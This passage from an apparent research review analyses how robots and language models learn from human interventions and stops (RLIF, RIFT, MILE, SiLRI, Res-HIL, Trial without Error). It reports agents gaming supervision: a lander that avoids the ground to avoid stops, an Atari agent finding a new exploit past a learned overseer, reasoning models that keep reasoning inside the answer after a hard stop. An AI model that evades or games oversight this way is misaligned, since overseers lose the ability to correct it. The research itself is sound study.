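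Random timing worked well on the walker with the strong expert (107) and badly with the weak one (19). A randomly timed penalty carries no information about the robot's mistakes. But it can fall only on the robot's actions, not on the expert's while she is in control, so it gives the robot a reason to imitate her. That probably explains why the results differed between the two experts.

Luo and colleagues also varied the supervisor's judgement on the walker, by training her value function on data from better or worse experts.

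| Expert's own score | Poor judge (10) | Middling judge (60) | Good judge (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The robot learned more from a supervisor with good judgement who walked badly than from one with poor judgement who walked well, though the score of 79 varied widely between runs. The right-hand column repeats the results in the main table, so the strong walker scores all come from a supervisor with excellent judgement.

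Even excellent judgement doesn't fully explain these results. The value-based rule compares the robot's action with the expert's own. A robot that copied the 20-point walker exactly would receive only accidental interventions, and so would a robot that walked much better. The penalty therefore gives no clear reason to improve on the expert, so something else probably helped. One candidate is the starting memory, which held 10 to 50 recordings from expert-level datasets, all free of penalties. The learning algorithm also mattered. When Luo and colleagues replaced RLPD with another algorithm, IQL, the average score under value-based interventions fell from 104 to 38 on the walker and from 109 to 27 on the hopper.

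### The guarantee

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy. Let V* be the value of that policy, V_judge the value of the policy by which the supervisor judges, and V_expert the value of the policy by which she acts. Then

RLIF's shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_expert) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger's shortfall ≤ V* − V_expert + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse an action must be before she intervenes, ε is how often the robot's choices differ from those of the policies it is measured against, and γ is the discount factor.

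Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the judge's 90 and the expert's 60, and the last term is 30 for both methods. RLIF then falls short of the best policy by at most 40, and DAgger by at most 70. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the theorem compares only the upper limits on these shortfalls. A DAgger robot that copied this expert perfectly would fall short by 40, which equals RLIF's upper limit.

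The proof also assumes a different supervisor from the one in the experiments. The supervisor in the proof compares the robot's action with what both the expert's policy and the judge's policy would do, and the expert's own actions must pass both tests. An expert much worse than the judge can pass only if δ is large, which makes the last term large as well. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a bad driver with excellent judgement, the case in which the simulated results were most striking.

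### A person at the controls

The rule might still not resemble how people intervene, so Luo and colleagues tried RLIF on a real seven-jointed arm with a human operator. In one task, the arm had to use camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse and returned it by letting go. Training started from five imperfect demonstrations.

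The arm succeeded at the peg task in all 20 test trials after six rounds of interaction, which took about 20 minutes including resets and computation. It unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. This is fast learning for tasks with no programmed reward, but 20 trials is a small sample. An arm with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in all 20 about one time in twenty.

The arm made ten decisions per second, so the penalty fell on the action a tenth of a second before the operator touched the mouse. If the operator took half a second to react, that action came after the mistake, and the algorithm had to propagate the penalty back to the mistake itself. The test suggests that the algorithm could do this for movements lasting at most five seconds. The test doesn't show how much of the success came from the timing, because the operator's corrective actions were also stored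 in the memory.

### When avoiding stops is enough

As the previous section explained, a penalty can reward a robot for working out of the supervisor's sight. It can also fail when she sees everything. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study the second problem with an emergency stop. The supervisor can end the run but never takes over, and the probability that she ends it depends on the situation and the robot's action.

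Suppose we list the share of time a policy spends on each combination of situation and action. The expected number of stops is a weighted sum of these shares. The set of all possible lists is a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and the lists with the fewest expected stops form one of its faces. That face may be a single corner or a large flat side.

- If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best policy's, the face is a corner. Only the best policy remains, and a robot that avoids stops must find it.
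- If she stops only one particular bad action in one particular situation, the face is large. It contains the best policy and a great many useless ones.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the supervisor's stops are by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face. If that difference is at most ε, whichever policy the robot learns is within ε of the best one on the face. For the learned policy to be close to the best policy overall, the supervisor must also let the best policy run. If two or more distinct patterns of behaviour remain, no method of choosing among them can work for every task, because whichever one a learner picks, some reward function would make another better.

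Their main theorem describes which policy a learner does pick. It assumes that some policy avoids stops entirely. The learner minimises stops plus a small weight ω times its distance from a reference policy, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As ω shrinks towards zero, the result is the same as

- removing every action that triggers a stop or leads somewhere that makes a stop unavoidable, and then
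- maximising the average of log π_ref(a|s) plus the policy's randomness, where π_ref(a|s) is the probability that the reference policy takes action a in situation s.

RLIF's algorithm encourages randomness without favouring any particular action, which amounts to using a reference policy that chooses every action equally often. The paper's method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), uses as its reference the policy the robot had before the interventions began, typically one learned from demonstrations.

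A single choice shows the difference. A robot arm can grab a wine glass roughly, carry it carefully, wave its gripper about or stand still. The supervisor stops only the rough grab.

| Action | Policy before the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab roughly | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Carry carefully | 40% | 33% | 80% |
| Wave about | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| Stand still | 5% | 33% | 10% |

Both methods eliminate the rough grab. RLIF spreads its choices evenly over the actions she permits, so it carries the glass less often than before. RIFT keeps the old proportions among the permitted actions, so it carries the glass twice as often as before.

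RIFT does well here because the old policy already favoured careful carrying. If the old policy had stood still 40% of the time and carried carefully 5% of the time, RIFT would stand still 80% of the time and carry the glass only 10% of the time, which is worse than RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues built a similar case by using a starting policy that had learned only from stops. That policy succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that. They prove that RIFT never increases the rate of stops above the starting policy's, but the proof doesn't cover finishing the task.

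### Landing on the Moon

The simulated lunar lander shows the same failure over many steps. The supervisor stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. When Pronovost and colleagues made the rule so strict that it would have stopped their expert pilot too, RIFT approached more slowly than the expert did and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Under a rule about horizontal movement, some RIFT landers crashed because the rule didn't cover crashing.

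In another set of runs, the supervisor knew the true value of every action and stopped the lander when its choice fell too far below the best one. Pronovost and colleagues then delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps. (If the run ended during the delay, the stop fell on its final step.)

| Delay in steps | RLIF lands successfully | RIFT lands successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
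| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

If the lander descends too fast and then fires its engine to slow down, a delayed penalty may fall on firing the engine. RLIF's results varied widely between runs, so the fluctuations at shorter delays mean little, but its performance clearly collapses by a delay of 32 steps. RIFT still performs well with delayed stops, probably because its starting policy favours landing even when the stops give little information about which action was wrong.

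Missed stops harmed RIFT less than false ones did. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps at which she should have intervened, RIFT landed 95% of the time and RLIF 20%. When 99% of good runs ended in a false stop, RIFT landed 61% of the time and RLIF 59%, too small a difference to rank them. Missing most stops only makes the average penalty smaller, whereas a false stop ends the run, so the learner gets no data on what would have followed.

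As with safe interruptibility, the way stops are recorded affects what the program learns. A learning program normally assumes that no reward follows the end of a run. When Pronovost and colleagues recorded stops as ends of runs, the lander learned to avoid them even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by having the program estimate what the lander would have earned if the run had continued.

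These comparisons are somewhat unfair to RLIF as Luo and colleagues designed it, because an emergency stop gives it no corrective actions to learn from. But they do properly test the narrower claim that the timing of interventions can replace a reward, which holds when the supervisor intervenes in nearly everything that isn't good work.

### Language models interrupted by script

Two 2026 papers use programmed messages to interrupt language models and test whether a model can use an interruption to finish its current task. Neither tests learning from interruptions in the sense of RLIF, since the models' weights never change and nothing carries over to the next task. The messages also include an explanation of what the user wants, which a stop button can't provide.

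*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's management system and a map. A language model rewrote each task as a faulty opening request followed by a message that repairs it, and the researchers reviewed the rewritten tasks. The second message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects an error (a revision) or removes an unwanted condition (a retraction).

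The agent first carried out the whole faulty request so that the program could count its actions. The program then replayed the run up to a set point, by default 60% of the way through, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The table shows the percentage of tasks that six models from 2025 completed. The figures in brackets are for agents that never got the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
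|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

Every model used the messages, which seldom ruined a run that would otherwise have succeeded. It is harder to tell how much difficulty the interruption itself caused, because the comparison agents never received the missing information. A low score could mean that a model handles interruptions badly or just that it finds the websites hard. Newer models would probably do better at both.

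One failed run shows a problem specific to interruptions: an agent interrupted midway has to correct what it has already done as well as change its plan. The user asked whether walking or driving to a university would be quicker, then gave a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route.

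Zou and colleagues also moved the interruption to 20%, 40% and 80% of the run. Opus did worst with the earliest interruption (47%) and about equally well with the others (55% to 57%). The researchers conclude that late interruptions harm weaker models' performance more, but the evidence is weak. The printed results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four positions, so at least one set was presumably copied by mistake.

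Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models while they were still thinking. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers cut into this text at points between 10% and 90% of its usual length, on mathematics and programming problems. They mainly used models with public weights, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because commercial services don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning. They tried three kinds of interruption:

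- A hard stop closed the reasoning and demanded an answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning already done. But on hard problems, models stopped early often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could be up to ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they put the extra reasoning in the code's comments.
- A request to hurry usually shortened the work. On hard problems, some models gave up reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 30% of its attempts at competition mathematics when interrupted 30% of the way through.
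- A correction to the problem reduced accuracy by up to 60% when it came late. Models often doubted the correction and kept working on the original problem, even though their instructions had told them to expect updates.

The third failure looks a little like Carey's faulty robot, which treated a shutdown command as a random mistake. Wu and colleagues reduced it by adding a few sentences to the model's reasoning, written in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on easier mathematics but not on competition problems or programming. The remedy is uncomfortable because the model hadn't verified anything, and the same sentences would presumably make it trust a false update too.

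The hard-stop result matters for learning from stops. If the model carried on reasoning under another heading, the record "the user stopped the reasoning here" would be wrong about what happened next. Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, with penalties for all three failures, but leave this to later work.

### What a program can't stand in for

A programmed supervisor usually behaves the way the learning method requires. RLIF works if interventions tend to follow bad actions, and the value-based rule computes which actions are bad and intervenes on that basis. As with the simulated stops discussed earlier, the results can't show that people supervise this way.

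Programmed mistakes are also more regular than human ones. In the lander experiments, every delay was the same length and false stops came at random, whereas a jumpy person's would come mainly at fast movements. A program applies the same standard on every run, but a person may get bored, or come to trust the robot and stop watching. Finding out how people time their interventions requires observing them.

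Pronovost and colleagues trained their lander for 2.5 million steps. At ten decisions per second, the rate of the real robot arm that Luo and colleagues used, a human supervisor would have to watch for about 69 hours. The arm needed only minutes, but its tasks were short, it started from demonstrations, and an operator could show it what to do.

The scripted messages to language models are also unusually helpful, because each one is correct, clearly worded and necessary for completing the task. Real users interrupt with vague complaints, change their minds, or insist on something false. An agent that had learned to accept every correction would do badly with real users even though it would do well on both benchmarks.

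## Experiments with people supervising a learning machine

When a person takes over from a robot arm, the log records when she took over, how she then moved the arm, and the long periods when she did nothing. With an off switch, the log records only when she stopped the robot and when she let it run. Most recent robot studies rely heavily on the movements, so their success doesn't show whether a robot can learn from being stopped unless the experiment separates the effect of the movements from the effect of the interruption.

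### Vetoes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a machine to learn by trial and error without ever doing something a person considers unacceptable. Their agents played three Atari games, with two of the researchers acting as overseers. Before each move, the overseer saw what the agent proposed and could block it. If the overseer blocked it, the agent received a penalty and a safer move was played instead, either one fixed in advance or the agent's next choice. Almost all of the agent's information about what was unacceptable therefore came from the overseer's vetoes.

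No outcome in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers picked some to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was dying on the first level. A person can prevent each of these at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

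The overseer watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the overseer from the moves the overseer had blocked and those they had let through. The Blocker supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents supervised by the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, they died about once in 10,000 frames, compared with once in 200 without supervision.

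An early Blocker did much worse in Road Runner. A player that dies at the right moment returns to part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second, and learning agents tend to discover this. The early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing it, but after 16 million frames the agent found another through random exploration. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. This looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to its unsupervised level.

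Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Even overseers who had designed the experiment made mistakes in their vetoes, and those mistakes seem to have greatly increased the death rate.

### Why a penalty alone didn't work

Another group of agents received the penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked them once the human overseer had left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them.

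To find out why, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose its moves with some randomness.

| How the agent chose moves | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
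| Always its top-rated move | 0.079 | 0 |

Randomness explains little of this, since the agent that always played its top-rated move did worst while it was learning. The main cause was forgetting. Once the agent avoided the bottom of the screen, it no longer received penalties there, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned from them. The probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%, and it had to repeat the mistake from time to time to relearn to avoid it.

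Human supervision takes longer when catastrophes are rare. The total time is the number of seconds the overseer spends on each frame, multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong, this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If it had behaved that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, the researchers estimated that supervision would take at least a year.

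### A safety driver who ends the run

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a safety driver's interventions to train a real car, a small electric Renault with one forward-facing camera. The car controlled its own steering and speed along 250 metres of private road. Its reward at each moment was its forward speed, and a run ended when the driver took over by steering, braking, pressing the accelerator, switching off the automation or hitting the emergency stop. The value of a situation was therefore roughly the distance the car would be expected to cover before the driver intervened.

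The driver then steered the car back to the centre of the lane, but the learning program did not use that steering. The experiment is therefore an unusually clear example of learning from the stop itself, although the car was also rewarded for speed, which kept it from learning to stand still.

| What drove the car | Training runs | Training time | Takeovers in the test | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
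| Random actions | none | none | 34 | 7 |
| Straight ahead at a constant speed | none | none | 11 | 23 |
| Learning from raw images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 | 143 |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 | no takeovers |

The car that learned from compressed images had driven 196 metres in training, less than the length of the road. These figures come from each version's best performance on one quiet road, so we can't judge from them how reliably the method works.

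A takeover lowered the car's score only by ending a run that was earning points, since there was no explicit penalty. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so at a constant speed the most a takeover could take away was the value of about ten steps of driving. The method depends on the rewards being positive. If the car had lost a point for every second on the road, as many robots do in training, ending the run would have stopped the losses, and the car might have learned to make the driver take over.

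The driver could also cancel a run with an "undo" command, which deleted the run and restored the car's earlier policy. She used it when she had taken over because another motorist wanted to use the road, not because of how the car was driving. This is a simple answer to the problem of the ringing phone, because the person who stops the car also reports whether its driving was the reason. It takes little effort when a driver is sitting in the car to supervise a few dozen runs. It would be harder to arrange with thousands of customers, who have no reason to report why they stopped a machine.

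Kendall and colleagues expected their signal to fade, because a better car gives the driver fewer reasons to intervene. They also pointed out that a car trained to postpone takeovers might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic.

### Treating silence as "good enough"

Most of the time, a supervisor does not intervene, and a method that learns only from takeovers learns nothing from those periods. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats the actions she doesn't interrupt as good enough. According to *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), the earlier method does this by constraining the cost that the robot's learned value function assigns to those actions.

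A simple loss shows how such a constraint can work. Suppose the robot learns a cost C for every action in every situation, and B is the highest cost that the supervisor tolerates. Then the loss is

- max(0, C − B) for an action that she let pass
- max(0, B − C) for an action that made her take over.

With B = 1, an uninterrupted action with an estimated cost of 0.4 adds nothing to the loss, and one with an estimated cost of 1.5 adds 0.5. The robot would lower the second estimate to 1 and no further. Nothing in this loss requires the action to be the best one available. This assumes less than copying the action would, and is probably closer to what she means by not intervening, because a person can let an arm carry a plate along a clumsy route without endorsing the route. Two later methods, IWR and Sirius, do train a robot to copy its own uninterrupted actions, though they weight these differently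 from the human's corrections.

A supervisor may tolerate a clumsy movement because it is harmless, because the controls are awkward or because she expects the robot to recover. A fixed threshold B is a weakness because it can't distinguish these reasons.

### Modelling why she steps in

Korkmaz and Bıyık try to model her decision itself. They assume that she compares the action she would take herself with the action she expects from the robot, because on a real robot she usually has to decide before she sees what it will do. If her own action would be a, she steps in with probability

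Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

where Q is the value of an action in situation s, a′ is the action she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. To get the overall chance that she steps in, the model averages over the actions she might choose, using the noisily rational formula.

The table gives some made-up values of the gap between her action and the one she expects from the robot.

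| How much better her own action would be | Chance that she steps in if c = 1 | Chance that she steps in if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |

The effort changes how much her silence reveals about the gap. If c is 1, she is about 37 times as likely to stay silent when the gap is 0 as when it is 3. If c is 2, she is only about 6 times as likely. The earlier two-option formula for a stop button has no term for effort, so it would overstate how much silence reveals when someone's controls are awkward.

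The robot doesn't know Q. But under the noisily rational formula, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities, so the robot can work with a policy and never estimate values. It trains one neural network to predict what she would do, and this network becomes the robot's own policy. A second network predicts what she expects the robot to do. The loss for continuous movements is

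½ × (error in predicting whether she steps in) + ½ × (error in predicting what she does after stepping in)

The first error is −ln p when she steps in and −ln(1 − p) when she doesn't, where p is the predicted probability that she steps in. The second is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives her action. When she stays silent, training lowers p by making the action she expects from the robot look nearly as good as her own. Her silence can therefore improve the policy even though it provides no action to copy.

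### Testing the model on ten people

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE in four simulated tasks, where it did at least as well as every rival method. But MILE's own model determined when the simulated human stepped in, which gave the method an advantage.

The next experiment used a real six-jointed arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its starting policy, learned from 120 recorded demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. A person could take over at any time with a game controller. After four rounds of three attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the methods that learned only by imitation barely improved.

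In the most informative test for our purposes, ten participants aged 20 to 28 supervised the same arm and took over whenever they liked. Each first watched the robot make three attempts, to learn what to expect from it. They controlled it 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted when they would step in better than a rule that always predicted they wouldn't, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds. Most participants rated the resulting robot's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

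This directly compares a model of intervention with people's actual decisions, which none of the simulated studies could do. The comparison is modest, partly because the rule that always predicts silence is a weak baseline. It is right 60% to 70% of the time but never identifies an intervention. Moreover, a model can predict when people step in even if its Q doesn't represent what they care about. The values of c, which range from 3 to 150 across tasks, don't measure human effort either, because the researchers chose them by hand, partly to account for the large differences in the scale of the logarithms from one policy to another.

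MILE also uses only the current situation, though Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people may deliberately wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking over. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people know what the robot will do, which is more plausible after three demonstrations than when they first encounter it.

### Learning from imperfect corrections

In most recent robot studies, the person does much more than stop the arm. A common starting point is HIL-SERL, in which an operator takes over with a joystick-like device and the program stores her movements alongside earlier demonstrations. The robot then learns from a reward for completing the task, with no penalty for making her intervene.

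Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, tried to use the operator's movements more selectively. They observed that people act consistently in some situations, such as picking up a decorative knot, and inconsistently in others, such as getting it onto a small hook. Their method, SiLRI, keeps the robot close to the operator's average action where she is consistent, and lets it depart further where she isn't. The loss for the robot's policy is

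(−Q + λ × squared distance from her average action) / (1 + λ)

where λ depends on the situation. It rises when the robot strays beyond the allowed distance and falls when it stays within it. In one task, λ climbed above 1 early in training, so that imitation had more than half of the weight, and later settled around 0.3, which gives imitation a little under a quarter.

Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds of robot arm on eight tasks, for 40 to 65 minutes each, starting from 20 demonstrations. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. The table shows success rates over 15 trials for four of the tasks, first under normal conditions and then when the experimenters moved the object at an awkward moment. HG-DAgger, which learns only by copying, was also compared with RLIF.

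| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93%, then 7% | 93%, then 33% | 100%, then 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53%, then 27% | 27%, then 20% | 67%, then 47% |
| Hang a knot on a hook | 53%, then 27% | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87%, then 27% | 47%, then 27% | 87%, then 80% |

The operator's skill mattered as well. A practised operator needed 99 steps on average to push the block into place, and an unpractised one needed 125. Averaged over the two operators' training runs, SiLRI ended at about 74% and HG-DAgger at 63%, and HG-DAgger's results varied much more. The comparison included only two operators, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

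### Operators who follow instructions

The rules that Zhao and colleagues gave their operators are as revealing as the results. They found that intervening at every small mistake slowed the learning down, so they wrote a procedure:

- Complete the task by hand for the first three to five attempts.
- After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
- If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, intervene earlier next time, at the point where the error begins.
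- If it fails five times in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

They admit that nobody can follow this guideline strictly. Under these rules, a lack of intervention often means that the robot is failing and the operator is letting it explore. A method that counted uninterrupted actions as good enough would therefore misjudge the worst attempts. The operator makes the first takeovers whatever the robot does, so those aren't reactions to mistakes either.

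SiLRI can tolerate this because it doesn't use the absence of an intervention as information or penalise stops. But the procedure makes logs from such experiments poor evidence about how people intervene when nobody has told them what the algorithm needs. It may also cause problems for anyone who reuses the logs to train a different method.

### Comparing her action with the one she rejected

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, take some information from the stop itself. When the operator overrides the arm, the program stores both her action and the action that the robot had proposed at that moment. Her takeover then counts as a comparison between the two. If a is the robot's current action, the extra loss is

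gate × (distance from a to her action − distance from a to the rejected action)

The gate is a learned number between 0 and 1. It is large where the robot's value estimate for her action is still higher than for the action the robot would now take, and training pushes the gate towards 0 in situations where she didn't intervene.

Suppose the arm approaches a glass at 10 centimetres per second and she slows it to 4. Ignoring the gate, the loss is 6 at the rejected speed and −6 at hers. At 2 centimetres per second it is also −6, because that is 2 away from her speed and 8 away from the rejected one. Along a single dimension, then, the loss is equally low at her speed and at any slower one. It trains the robot to be at least as cautious as she was, whereas a robot that simply copied her would aim for 4.

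Mo and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with three tasks. The arm also learned from a small set of successful demonstrations and from a reward of 1 for each success. The table shows how often the trained arm succeeded without help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell from above | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball to a target | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
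| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

The operators also intervened less as training went on. The bell task shows that a reward for success can leave out how the robot should do the task. Without the comparisons, the robot tended to reach the bell quickly by moving sideways near the button, which risked knocking the bell over. By intervening, the operator signaled that the robot should come from above.

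Mo and colleagues also tested HACO, an older method that learns from interventions without using the task reward. It succeeded in at most 6% of attempts on any task. RLIF, by contrast, succeeded on a real arm without a task reward. The tasks and algorithms differ too much to say which result is more typical, but together they suggest that learning from interventions alone is unreliable on real robots.

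### A penalty that reaches back

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) spreads the penalty over the last three steps before a takeover, because the final action may not be the one that caused it. The last step loses 0.05 points, the one before it 0.03 and the one before that 0.018. The robot arm made seven decisions per second, so the penalty covers a little over four tenths of a second. It applies only to the first two takeovers in each attempt, because a clumsy robot could otherwise collect so many penalties that they outweighed the reward of 10 for success.

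The arm starts with a fixed policy learned from 20 demonstrations. A second policy learns small adjustments to it, starting from zero. When the operator takes over, the program calculates the difference between her action and the original policy's, and trains the second policy to reproduce that difference. Each takeover therefore supplies a correction to copy as well as a penalty.

The table gives the policy's success rates before and after online training, which lasted up to 20 minutes for the easier peg task and 45 minutes for the others.

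| Task | Before training | HIL-SERL after 10 minutes | HIL-SERL at the end | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, easier version | 36% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a peg, harder version | 28% | 30% | 94% | 64% | 96% |
| Fit a lid into a vent | 44% | 10% | 84% | 50% | 100% |
| Route a cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 88% |
| Route a cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 100% |

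The researchers repeated each training run three times and tested the arm from 50 starting positions. On the vent task, HIL-SERL was nearly three times as fast as Res-HIL. It failed mostly because it pushed the lid straight through the opening, whereas the operators wanted one edge in first to avoid damage. Here again, people's corrections reflected a preference that the reward for finishing didn't include.

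### How much work the operators do

These training times are short, but the operators are busy during them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, recorded human intervention rates under HIL-SERL ranging from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel. At 77%, the person is doing most of the task. Iavorskaia and colleagues needed less help, and on the easier peg task the operator's share of the control fell almost to zero as the arm learned.

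Lin and colleagues reduced the average rate of human intervention from 54% to 0.77% by letting a program decide when to help the robot. The program can steer the arm back towards a recorded successful movement or hand over to a scripted controller, and it learns which works better. The average success rate rose from 84% to 90%. The method saves a great deal of labour, but the program's takeovers are based on its estimate of the task reward, so the robot can't learn from them about any human wishes that the designers left out of that reward.

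### What the stop adds to the correction

Iavorskaia and colleagues come closest to measuring the effects of the stop and the correction separately, by removing parts of their method one at a time on the easier peg task.

| Version | Success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Without the penalty for takeovers | 92% | 30 minutes, still improving or unstable |
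| Without copying the corrections | 20% | 30 minutes, still improving or unstable |
| Without either, and without starting the adjustments at zero | 24% | 20 minutes |

The penalty clearly helped a robot that also copied the corrections. Without the penalty, the arm hadn't settled after 30 minutes and the operator had to keep intervening. But the penalty doesn't seem to have helped a robot that didn't copy the corrections. That robot did about as well as one with neither the penalty nor copying, and worse than the original policy, which succeeded 36% of the time before any online training.

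The penalty's usefulness is a little surprising given its size. Even two full penalties in one attempt add up to less than 0.2 points, against 10 for success. With the researchers' discount factor, delaying success by a single step near the end lowers the discounted reward by 0.3. The penalty probably helps because it matters early in training, when the arm rarely succeeds and has little else to learn from. A larger penalty might have been more effective by itself, as RLIF's was, but the experiment didn't vary the penalty's size.

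Even "without copying", the program stored the operator's corrective movements, and half of every training batch came from those movements and the demonstrations. The 20% figure therefore does not measure what the arm would have learned from an off switch.

Mo and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the corrections less informative. In their sandbag task, the operator normally moved the arm back towards a good path. In a second set of runs, she only moved it away from danger, to a safe region that needn't be any closer to the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Such an intervention resembles a stop, because the learner can tell from it that the action was wrong but very little about what to do instead. The comparison with the rejected action made OHP-RL less dependent on a well-aimed correction. But Mo and colleagues didn't test OHP-RL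 with the rejected action removed, so we can't tell how much of its remaining success came from that comparison.

An older driving study had already distinguished between learning from an intervention and learning from the demonstration that follows. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, penalised a simulated car when a takeover began and also trained it to copy the steering or braking that followed. They report that both parts helped. A car that received only the penalty learned more slowly than one that also copied. When they replaced a third of the human actions with random ones, the car that copied got 2.1% worse on average and the car that didn't copy got 3.6% better, so ignoring the content of a correction can help when the correction is bad.

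That study can't show how useful a person's decision to intervene is to the learner, though. To make the comparisons fair, Wu and colleagues trained the cars with a model of human driving, and fixed rules rather than people decided when the model took over. The program also applied the penalty to the first step under human control, so it lowered the estimated value of the human's first correction and affected the estimate for the car's mistake only indirectly.

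The other studies contain no test that separates the two:

- Zhao and colleagues removed the imitation term from SiLRI, and the arm learned to close the bin about 13 minutes later but about as well. This measures the value of copying. SiLRI doesn't use the stop as a signal, so there was nothing to remove on that side.
- Korkmaz and Bıyık didn't train MILE without its prediction of when people step in. HG-DAgger comes near to that, because it learns only from what people do after taking over, and it did worse on the real arm. But the two methods differ in other ways too.
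- Saunders and colleagues separated blocking from penalising, and Kendall and colleagues learned only from the end of the run. Neither had a version that learned from corrective actions.

A proper test would have the same people supervise the same robot under several conditions. In one, a takeover would only freeze the arm and count as a penalty. In another, the robot would learn from the operator's movements without any record of when she took over. In a third, it would learn from both the penalty and the movements. The first condition freezes the arm because an operator who takes over normally also moves it. If she lifts the gripper over the hole, that attempt is more likely to succeed, and the robot can collect the reward and learn from it even if its software doesn't register the intervention.

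## Observations of when people intervene

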